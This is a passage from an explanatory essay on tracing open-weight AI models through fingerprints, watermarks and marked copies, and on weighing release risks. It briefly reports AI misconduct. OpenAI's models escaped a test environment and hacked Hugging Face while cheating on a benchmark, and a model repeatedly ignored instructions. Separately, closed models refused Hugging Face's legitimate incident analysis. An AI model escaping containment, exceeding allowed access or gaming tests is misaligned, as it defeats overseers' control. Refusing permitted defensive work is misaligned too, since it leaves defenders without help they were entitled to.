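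There is less evidence on compression and merging. In their survey of tracing methods, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a related technique, REEF, as adapting well to pruning, a form of compression that removes the less important weights. The gap is bigger for merging. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods mostly assume a model has a single parent and do not deal with models that have several.

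A match between two models' weights shows that they are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. An investigator would need release dates and training records to determine that. Comparing weights also can't detect that a model learned from another model's answers without using its weights. It would link the chatbot Alpaca to Llama, for example, but not to the OpenAI model whose answers Alpaca learned from.

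The main practical limit is that the tester needs both sets of weights. The test therefore suits a dispute like the one over Llama3-V, which its makers released in 2024 without crediting the Chinese model it derived from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Xu and colleagues recount that the makers admitted the violation and withdrew the model after public criticism. A company that offers only hosted access would probably have to cooperate, or face a court order, before anyone could make the same comparison.

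### Questions with planted answers

A developer can test whether a service uses its model even if the service's operator hides the weights. Before release, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Later, it asks the service that question and checks whether the answer matches.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods of this kind. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the developer plants eight questions made of random characters, all with the same random answer, and claims a match if a model gives that answer to at least one of them. Scalable Fingerprinting uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly odd answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

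The researchers planted both kinds of answer in three models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, then changed the models in various ways and ran five checks after each change. Both methods succeeded in every check on the largest model before it was changed, and neither gave a match on a model without planted answers.

Changes to the model did more damage to the larger set of questions. When the researchers compressed the 8-billion-weight model to four bits per weight, the eight random questions still worked every time, but the set of 1,024 worked in only one check out of five. Pruning half the weights disabled both sets. The researchers also fine-tuned the model in six ways, on general questions or mathematics. Afterwards, the large set failed every check, while the eight random questions worked 40 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from zero to 100 per cent.

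Planted answers are fragile because the model has memorised particular strings, which a small change to the weights can erase. Adding more questions doesn't help much if the same change erases all the answers. Some researchers have tried to prepare for merging. In MergePrint, a method Xu and colleagues describe, researchers choose the secret questions by trying them on a merged model before planting them.

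### Watermarks in a model's writing

Another approach marks everything the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program picks one.

A common type of watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes with the preceding token. The program generating the text then makes green tokens slightly more likely. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, about 25 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text will be green, and measurably more in watermarked text. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

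This watermark works for hosted models because the developer runs the program that picks the tokens. People who download the weights run their own program, and the preference for green tokens is not in the weights, so their output carries the watermark only if they choose to add it.

Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark into the weights. One method, distillation, trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself until it favours green tokens on its own. Another, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights. The developer records these numbers and later checks whether a text shows their influence.

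In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested how well such marks survive changes to a model. They marked a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, modified it, had each version write 100 passages of about 200 tokens, and counted how many the detector recognised. They set the detector so that it would wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts.

| Change to the marked model | Passages detected, distilled watermark | Passages detected, GaussMark |
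|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to four bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression hardly affects these marks, because it is meant to shrink the model without changing its behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary text teaches the model to write without the watermark, and merging it with an unmarked model weakens the watermark. When the unmarked model made up nine-tenths of the mixture, the detector recognised the distilled watermark in only 4 per cent of passages, no better than chance.

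The merging test was harsher than most real cases because it used an unmarked original, which the developer never published. People who download a marked model usually merge it with other descendants of the same release, which also have the mark. The fine-tuning results are more worrying because people routinely fine-tune the models they download. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an older type of model, watermarks lasted longer when the model was trained on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked text instead of 40 million. Long fine-tuning on general text still weakened them, and training a large model on that much watermarked text would be expensive.

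A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also too high for many purposes. A website that scanned a million human-written messages would wrongly attribute about 50,000 of them to the model. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of texts. At that rate, detection of a distilled watermark fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28 and 40 per cent on other subjects. Detection of GaussMark fell from about 89 to 34 per cent after an even merge.

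They also found a way to make the watermark more resistant to merging. At each step of training, the developer forms a temporary mixture of the marked model and the unmarked original:

merged weights = α × marked weights + (1 − α) × original weights

The developer picks α at random between 0.1 and 1, then adjusts the marked model so that the mixture writes watermarked text. The model therefore learns a watermark that survives dilution. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points and as much as 51, with no loss of quality compared with an ordinary distilled watermark. Merging two fine-tuned descendants could restore some of the watermark that fine-tuning had weakened. This advance matters because people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models. But the researchers tested only models with 3 billion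 and 8 billion weights, and fine-tuning alone still weakened the mark.

### Pooling a thousand answers

A developer trying to identify the model behind a suspect service, rather than the source of a single text, can request as much text as it likes from the service. The third method in the fingerprinting study relies on this. The developer distils a watermark into the model for one subject only, which was anything in French in the main tests, and trains the model to write normally on everything else. To check a suspect service, the developer sends it 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. Each answer has at most 200 tokens, and the whole check costs about 20 cents.

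The number of answers matters because small differences become convincing in large samples. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the detector calculates, in simplified form,

z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where g is the share of green tokens in the text and n is the number of tokens. The larger z is, the less likely it is that the text came from an unmarked model. The shares of green tokens in the following table are invented.

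| Text examined | Green tokens | z | Chance of this result without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, 200 tokens | 30% | 1.6 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 answers, 200,000 tokens | 30% | 52 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 answers from a model whose watermark has faded | 25.5% | 5.2 | About 1 in 8 million |

A watermark that has lost nine-tenths of its strength would be undetectable in a single answer but still clear across a thousand. This is why the fingerprint can survive fine-tuning that makes the same kind of watermark nearly useless for identifying single texts.

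Gloaguen and colleagues detected the French fingerprint in every check on all three models. The checks covered 25 common situations, including compression to four bits, pruning of half the weights and all six kinds of fine-tuning, and five chosen to be especially difficult. Further training on French conversations weakened the signal in each answer, but the fingerprint was still detectable across a thousand answers. It lowered the largest model's average score on a set of standard tests only from 63 to 62 per cent.

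Those results are much better than the ones for planted answers, but they come from small models. The main tests also left out merging, which badly damaged other watermarks. The detector gave no false alarms on the three unmarked models, but five checks on each are far too few to establish a rate as low as one in 10,000, so confidence in such a rate depends on the formula.

A fingerprint also does not prove who made a model. Someone could download another company's model, add a fingerprint and claim to have created it. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say a real owner would have other evidence, such as training data records and electricity bills. Apple's signature guarded against a similar fraud with songs.

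### Messages written into the weights

The methods described so far show whether a suspect model matches a known one. A developer can record more information by writing a message into the weights as a string of 0s and 1s. During or after training, the developer slightly adjusts selected weights so that applying a secret rule to them produces the message. Reading the message requires both the rule and the weights, so this method doesn't work on a service that reveals only the model's answers.

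Xu and colleagues measure success by the share of bits that the developer recovers correctly:

success rate = 1 − (1/n) × (number of bits that differ)

where n is the length of the message. If the developer embeds 100 bits and reads three of them wrongly, the success rate is 0.97. An unrelated model does not score zero, because reading bits from it is like tossing coins, and about half will match by luck. A score of 0.5 is therefore worthless, but a score of 0.8 on a 100-bit message is strong evidence. If each bit really is a coin toss, an unrelated model would match 80 or more of the 100 bits less than once in a billion times.

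One such method, EmMark, is for compressed models. It chooses which weights to adjust by their size and by how much they affect the model's activity, so that the message does little harm to the model. Xu and colleagues describe the message as robust to compression and fine-tuning, but this is a general judgement that can't be compared directly with the measured detection rates for the other methods. They also warn that nobody has systematically studied which weights are best for storing a message, and that longer messages can worsen the model's performance. Merging is a particular concern because averaging two models also averages the weights that store the message.

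### Two million suspects

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong matches when a developer searches widely. Suppose a developer checks two million hosted models with a test that wrongly matches one unrelated model in 10,000. It will get about 200 wrong matches. If 100 of the models derive from its own and the test finds them all, about two-thirds of the 300 matches will be wrong.

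The developer can require stronger evidence, such as a test that wrongly matches only one unrelated model in a billion, which would probably produce no wrong matches among two million. The French fingerprint can reach that standard if enough of the signal survives, because the developer can ask more questions. A weight comparison that uses 999 altered copies can't, because its lowest possible rate of wrong matches is one in 1,000, or about 2,000 among two million models. The tester would need many more copies or a second method to confirm each match.

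Stricter standards prevent only errors due to chance. A model can also pick up a watermark by training on text that a watermarked model wrote, and researchers sometimes use this method to add watermarks deliberately. A company that collects training text from the internet may not know where the text came from, so the French fingerprint might appear in its model even if it never copied the weights. A developer that finds such a match should treat it as a reason to investigate, and compare the weights if it can.

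The work also grows quickly with the number of models. Checking two million models with the French fingerprint would cost $400,000 at 20 cents each, and somebody would have to run every model that was available only as a file. Casper and colleagues estimate that working out how all the models on a platform like Hugging Face are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons, while users might upload thousands of new models a day. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model would need just one comparison for each suspect.

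### A different copy for each recipient

When a developer publishes weights, everyone downloads the same file. A mark in that file can show which model a copy came from, but not who downloaded it. To trace recipients, the developer would have to register each one and put a different mark in each copy, much as Apple put buyers' names in the songs they bought.

The mark must be long enough to give every recipient a different number. A mark of n bits can represent 2ⁿ numbers. Nineteen bits allow 524,288 and 20 bits allow 1,048,576, so a million recipients need at least 20 bits.

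In practice, 20 bits would be too few. With a million recipients, about 95 per cent of the possible numbers would be assigned, so a number with one wrong bit would almost always belong to another customer. If fine-tuning and compression gave each bit a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the developer would misread about 18 per cent of the numbers. Storing every bit five times and using the majority value would lengthen the mark to 100 bits, but only about one reading in 5,000 would be wrong, provided the errors were independent.

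Spare bits also help the developer recognize a file that it never marked. The developer will read some number from any file, and with only 20 bits, the number from an unmarked file would usually belong to a customer. If the five copies of each bit disagree about as often as coin tosses would, the file probably has no mark.

Error-correcting codes protect a number more efficiently than simple repetition. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme that encodes a user's number with one such code, Reed–Solomon, and stores the result by rearranging parts of the model in ways that do not affect its answers. If one layer has 32 interchangeable parts, they can be arranged in 32! ways, enough to store about 117 bits. The survey calls the mark highly resistant to pruning, compression, fine-tuning and tampering.

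Recipients may also combine their copies, sometimes innocently, as when two hospitals merge their fine-tuned versions. Averaging preserves the identifying bits on which the copies agree and can blur the rest, so the developer might identify neither hospital or, worse, wrongly identify a third customer. Mathematicians have designed codes that can still identify at least one of the combined copies, but their length must grow roughly with the square of the number of copies. Protecting against ten combined copies instead of two takes about 25 times as many bits.

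A few thousand bits take up almost no space among billions of weights. For some kinds of mark, the computing time needed to make the copies can be a greater obstacle. Scharff and colleagues needed about four hours on four graphics processors, or 16 processor-hours, to train an ordinary watermark into a model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, 50 separately marked copies would take 800 processor-hours, and a million would take 16 million. Writing a number directly into the weights can take much less computing time because it does not always require training.

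A developer that wants to trace leaked weights has to choose between two kinds of mark. It can write a number into each customer's copy, which can distinguish a million customers, but it needs the leaked file to read the number. It could instead train a separate watermark into each copy and identify the source of a leak from the answers of a service hosting the leaked model, but this is practical only for a small group of customers.

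Another drawback of separate copies is that customers could no longer check that their file was authentic against a single published checksum. Researchers repeating an experiment would also have slightly different files. The developer would have to check customers' identities, since a perfect mark is no use if the customer registered under a false name. Even with a real name, the mark has the same weakness as the label on Alice's lost iPod. If a thief takes the weights from a hospital's server, the mark will identify the hospital.

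Recipient tracing is much more promising for a small release. An identifier that distinguishes fifty companies needs only six bits before any redundancy is added, and the developer already knows who the companies are. Mistral's early-access model, which leaked, had been released in this way.

### Models on private computers

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who uses the model, even if the weights carry a fingerprint. Finding the fingerprint requires querying the model or inspecting its weights, and the developer can't do either when a fraudster runs the model at home.

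Casper and colleagues conclude that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a model is downloaded, its developer has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or share it. They call the monitoring of released models "methodologically underdeveloped" and add that developers acknowledge the gap. Their judgement is more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

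Some private use may still become visible. If a fraudster sends e-mails written by a watermarked model, a recipient could pass one to the developer for testing. But a single e-mail gives the developer little text to test, and the watermark may have faded. Watermarks work best where the model has many reasonable ways to continue a sentence. They are weaker in mathematics, where there is often only one correct next step, and probably in computer code for the same reason. Even a clear result would show only which model wrote the e-mail, and anyone who had downloaded that model could have sent it.

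Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect ways to learn about misuse. A developer can study how people abuse similar hosted models and assume that some do the same with downloaded ones. It can also examine modified versions that people publish and share incident reports with other companies. These methods can reveal that a type of misuse exists, but not how common it is or who is responsible. According to the framework, people can defeat marks in model weights with some effort, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators find the source afterwards.

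The companies that distribute and run open models are better placed to monitor their use. Tse and colleagues note that these companies have to take over checking customers' identities and monitoring use once the developer no longer controls access. The largest open models need so much computing power that many users will have to rent it. A company that runs the model for them can keep logs, as the original developer could have. A company that only rents out the machines may learn much less, and people with enough hardware of their own need neither kind of company.

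Few developers appear to have made tracing a priority. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten model families released in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each family was its organisation's most downloaded on Hugging Face. None of the reports mentioned a method for tracing the model. The researchers caution that developers may use methods they do not report, and a company might well keep a fingerprint secret so that nobody tries to remove it.

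## How does the harm from copied weights compare with the harm from copied songs?

A developer can't use tracing to see what people do with a model on their own computers. How much that matters depends on what those people could have done without the model. Jobs's best argument for unlocking songs was similar, that customers could already buy the same music on unprotected CDs. A developer might reasonably make the same argument about weights, since people can already download many capable models.

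### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Removing DRM from an EMI song in 2007 did almost no additional harm, because anyone who wanted an unprotected copy could already borrow a friend's CD, which had the same recording at higher sound quality.

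An existing open model can stand in for a new one only if it can do the same things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models get through simulated break-ins without human help. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A skilled hacker could take over at that point, but a novice probably couldn't. An open model that could finish the attack would give the novice a new ability, even if its average test scores were only a little higher.

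The new model should also be compared with models that people can use just as freely. Jobs could point to CDs, which already offered equally good copies of songs without DRM. A competitor's hosted model, even if it is just as capable, is more like a song with FairPlay because the competitor still controls access to it.

The harm from releasing weights also depends on how soon an equally capable model would be published anyway. If another company is certain to publish one in four months, a developer that releases its own model now adds only four months of misuse. This is a fair argument if the competitor has announced a date. It is weaker if each developer merely expects somebody else to go first, because they may then all release models that none would have released alone.

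Small increases in capability can also add up. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more capable than the one before, each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but the tenth is 63 per cent more capable than the model that preceded the first release.

### How far behind are open models?

Jobs's argument for release therefore gets weaker the further ahead a developer's model is of the best one people can already download. For a company with a leading closed model, that lead is roughly the gap between closed and open models, which several groups have measured.

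Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index that covers only cyber skills. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and compared the best open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

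| Source and date | Ability measured | How far the best open model trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The general gap rises and falls with each release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Three earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, had been 71, 130 and 95 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes a gap that resets with each round of releases. On cyber skills, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from its level during most of 2025, which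 was 6 to 10 months.

These figures may understate the gap because, as Raschka noted, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen.

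By Raschka's measure, Jobs's argument would have applied to Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, because people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The argument would not apply to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model on 3 December, which scored 368.

Even Ergo's position is less certain than those scores suggest, because a model can be mediocre overall but outstanding at something dangerous. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI launched in August 2026, beat two leading American models on a test of finding software flaws but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. To rely on the CD argument, a developer has to make the comparison separately for each dangerous ability.

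### A dollar a song

If the CD argument is wrong about songs, the harm is small. A pirated copy costs the owners at most the price of one sale, and usually less, because many people who copy a song would never have bought it. A million copies of a 99-cent song therefore cost them at most $990,000. Misuse of a capable model has no such limit, because the damage depends on the target. The same copy could help someone deface a blog or shut down a hospital's computers.

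The figures below are invented to show how this changes the calculation. They include only losses that would not have happened without the release.

| | Unlocked song | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Copies that cause a loss | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average loss from each | $1 | $1 million |
| Expected loss from ordinary misuse | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of a catastrophe | None | 1 in 10,000 |
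| Cost of the catastrophe | – | $100 billion |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | $0 | $10 million |
| Total expected loss | $200,000 | $20 million |

In this example, almost no one who downloads the model does any harm, and people who copy the song are far more likely to do some. The expected loss from the model is still 100 times greater, and half of it comes from an event that almost certainly won't happen.

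The model might still be worth releasing, because it does much more good than a song. If each download is worth $50 to the person who uses it, the benefits total $50 million, easily exceeding the losses. But the result depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises to $50 million, which equals the benefits.

Developers couldn't see the difference from experience. If each such release had a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 96 per cent chance of getting through 100 of them without one. The good record of past open models is therefore strong evidence about everyday misuse but weak evidence about disasters, especially as each new model can do more than the ones in that record.

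None of this applies to a model too weak to cause serious harm, such as a small one that transcribes speech. Its developer can decide whether to drop usage restrictions much as EMI decided whether to drop DRM from its songs.

### Other people's losses

The record companies decided whether to give up DRM, and they and their artists would have suffered most of the losses if piracy had risen. EMI could try the idea at its own expense while the other labels watched. The other labels' eventual agreement was good evidence that the risk was worth taking, because they stood to lose money if they were wrong.

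A model developer's decision to release weights is weaker evidence that the benefits outweigh the harm. If criminals use a released model to break into a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have heard of the developer. Economists call such harm an externality. A company has less reason to avoid a risk when others would suffer the harm, so it may release models that do more harm than good.

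The benefits also go to strangers. A small business that runs a free model pays the developer nothing, and neither does a student who learns from it. A developer that considers only its own profits may therefore withhold a model whose release would have helped people overall. Because self-interest can lead to the wrong decision in either direction, someone other than the developer should have a say when a model could be dangerous, a protection that outsiders did not need from EMI's decision.

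### Copies that change

Neither a song nor a model can be recalled once people have copied it. If piracy had soared in 2007, EMI could have put DRM on its next album, but not on songs that people had already copied. Similarly, a developer that regrets releasing a model can keep its next one on its own servers, but it can't take back the weights that people have already downloaded.

A song downloaded in 2007 sounds the same today, but people can make a copied model more capable by fine-tuning it or connecting it to software that lets it search the internet, run programs or keep notes during a long task. A model that failed a test of dangerous capabilities on the day of its release might pass a year later with better tools. AISI warned that its tests probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

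Running a model can also be cheap enough for an attacker to try many times. At advertised prices, one long run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help only with steps that the model sometimes gets right, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

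A model that is good at finding software flaws also becomes less dangerous over time, as people fix the flaws it can find. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The months before open models caught up gave those defenders a head start. Publishing a leading model's weights on the first day would remove that head start, but publishing the same weights a year later might do much less harm.

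### After the damage

A record company that traced a pirated song to the person who shared it could demand money to cover its loss, which was financial. Tracing a model after a serious attack provides less of a remedy, because the theft of victims' data can't be undone and the person responsible may be unable to pay for even a fraction of the damage.

Tracing can prevent harm only by deterring people, and the people a developer most needs to stop are often the hardest to deter this way. An employee of a company under contract with the developer has reason to be careful, because they can be identified and could lose their job. A fraudster who downloaded a public model under a false name has little to fear from a mark in the weights, and a foreign intelligence service has even less.

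This makes tracing useful against careless customers and leaks, but much less useful against the rare, disastrous misuse that accounts for half the expected loss in the example. That weakness hardly mattered for songs, because no single pirate could do much damage.

### Cyberattacks in tests and in practice

The case for treating weights differently from songs is much stronger if people can already do serious damage with open models. The evidence is most detailed for cyberattacks, and much of it concerns GLM-5.3.

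Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported on 29 September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws, from start to finish without human help. They judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what attackers could do, but said its abilities could also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the model's developer, so its judgment deserves some caution. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier.

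A month later, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to attack the Firefox browser. A browser's programmers may publish corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A criminal group could easily afford that, but so could a company that wanted to check how quickly it needed to send out its updates.

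The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Three out of thirteen is a modest score, but it is worrying because GLM-5.2 had been the leading open model only a few months earlier. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

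Simulations probably make attacks look easier than they are, because AISI's practice networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that gets through one might fail against a well-defended company but still succeed against a small charity with outdated software.

There is less evidence about real attacks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI companies' own investigations had found criminals and government-linked groups using AI in cyber operations. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI agent that took over other people's poorly secured AI models and used them to steal credentials, such as passwords, and to mine cryptocurrency. These cases show that criminals want to use AI and are learning how, but none is known to have depended on model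 weights the attackers had downloaded.

AI companies discover misuse mainly by monitoring their own servers, so their reports contain more cases involving hosted models than downloaded ones. We therefore can't tell from these reports whether misuse of downloaded models is rare, or common but undetected.

A major incident in 2026 involved closed models and no criminals. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, as Palmer reported in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (2026). The models used a previously unknown software flaw while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

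When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused its requests because the material looked dangerous, so its staff ran open models on their own machines instead. The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, and that controls meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. It doesn't show that publishing the weights of the models that carried out the attack would have been safer.

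### Biological weapons

The possible harm is greater in biology, but the evidence is weaker. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That is far from showing that the models would give such help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with PhDs on some chemistry and biology tasks, but answering difficult questions is only part of what a weapon would require.

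Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a neutral essay from August 2026, gives reasons for calm. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one. AI would probably make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of trouble would be a small attack, and governments would then react strongly. The essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack first.

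A government that waited for a first attack before banning open releases could block new models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had. So waiting works only if the models already in circulation are too weak to cause a larger disaster, even after people have improved them.

### The letter and the reply

The letter of 24 July 2026, signed by Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies, contains the main case for open weights. The signers argued that businesses and universities could build on advanced models without training their own, that competition would lower prices, and that customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argued that defenders needed models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, since those models could also be breached or misused.

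Some of these benefits are larger than anything DRM-free music offered. A customer with an unlocked song could change music players, whereas a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patients' records on site and know that no supplier will alter or withdraw the model it depends on.

The signers, who support open weights, also admitted that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse", and they did not promise that tracing would replace control. They treated this difficulty as a reason to strengthen defences, not to prohibit open weights.

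Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signers about access, competition and customers' control.

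He disagreed, and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. Weights could not be withdrawn once released. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deliver. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that evidence about each model would settle the question.

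Astral Codex Ten found the statement ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, supporting only harmless open models could come to mean opposing the best ones. However, Amodei said that new training methods might make open models safer.

The dispute over defenders probably has no single answer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right. Z.AI said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and each fix protects every user who installs it. But a hospital that installs updates slowly gets that protection late, while an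 attacker can use the model immediately.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic earns revenue by selling access to models that only it controls. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture. OpenAI is hard to place on either side because it signed the letter but also warned policymakers about powerful open models.

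Each side's admissions against its own interest are therefore more persuasive than its slogans. The signers, many of whom profit from open models, accepted that developers can't control weights after releasing them. Amodei, whose company competes with those models, accepted that they bring real benefits and that a ban would be the wrong remedy.

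## How could a developer loosen access and still trace the model?

A developer can give people more freedom with a model without immediately releasing its weights to the public. The table compares four arrangements, from a hosted model with fewer rules to a public download under a permissive licence.

| Arrangement | What the developer can still see | Whom it can identify | Can it withdraw access? | What honest users lose |
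|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with looser rules | Every request and answer it keeps on record | The account holder | Yes, at any time | Privacy, and any certainty that the model will stay available |
| Marked copies for registered recipients, with a no-sharing licence | Who received a copy, but not how they use it | The recipient whose copy leaked, if the file turns up | Only from future versions | Anonymity, and the right to share the model or their own versions of it |
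| Public release once stronger models exist | Everything until release, then only what people publish | Account holders until release, then nobody | Only until release | Several months' use of the weights |
| Immediate public release under a permissive licence | Only what people publish | Nobody, though a fingerprint may show which model they used | No | Almost nothing |

### Fewer rules on the developer's servers

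A developer can relax the rules for a hosted model without giving up any control over it. The developer could let the model answer questions from vetted security researchers that it refuses from everyone else. That would have helped Hugging Face's staff when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on their company. The developer could also let customers build competing products, or fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safeguards too, but in that case the developer can inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

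The developer can investigate misuse only if it keeps records. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its model Fable 5 to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admitted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy had "real costs for us with customers". Records also may not identify the user. If a travel company's app passes its customers' questions to the model, the developer sees the questions but may not know who typed them.

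Customers of a hosted model also depend on the developer and its government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day under an MIT licence and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. A hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have had good reason to consider GLM-5.2.

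Developers could also split a model between the customer's computer and their own servers. The customer would run most of it locally, but it would not work without the part on the servers, so the developer could still cut off a customer's access. Casper and colleagues describe two difficulties with this. The two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. Nobody yet knows how large that part would have to be in a leading model.

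### A marked copy for each customer

A hypothetical release shows how registered copies, the arrangement closest to iTunes Plus, might work.

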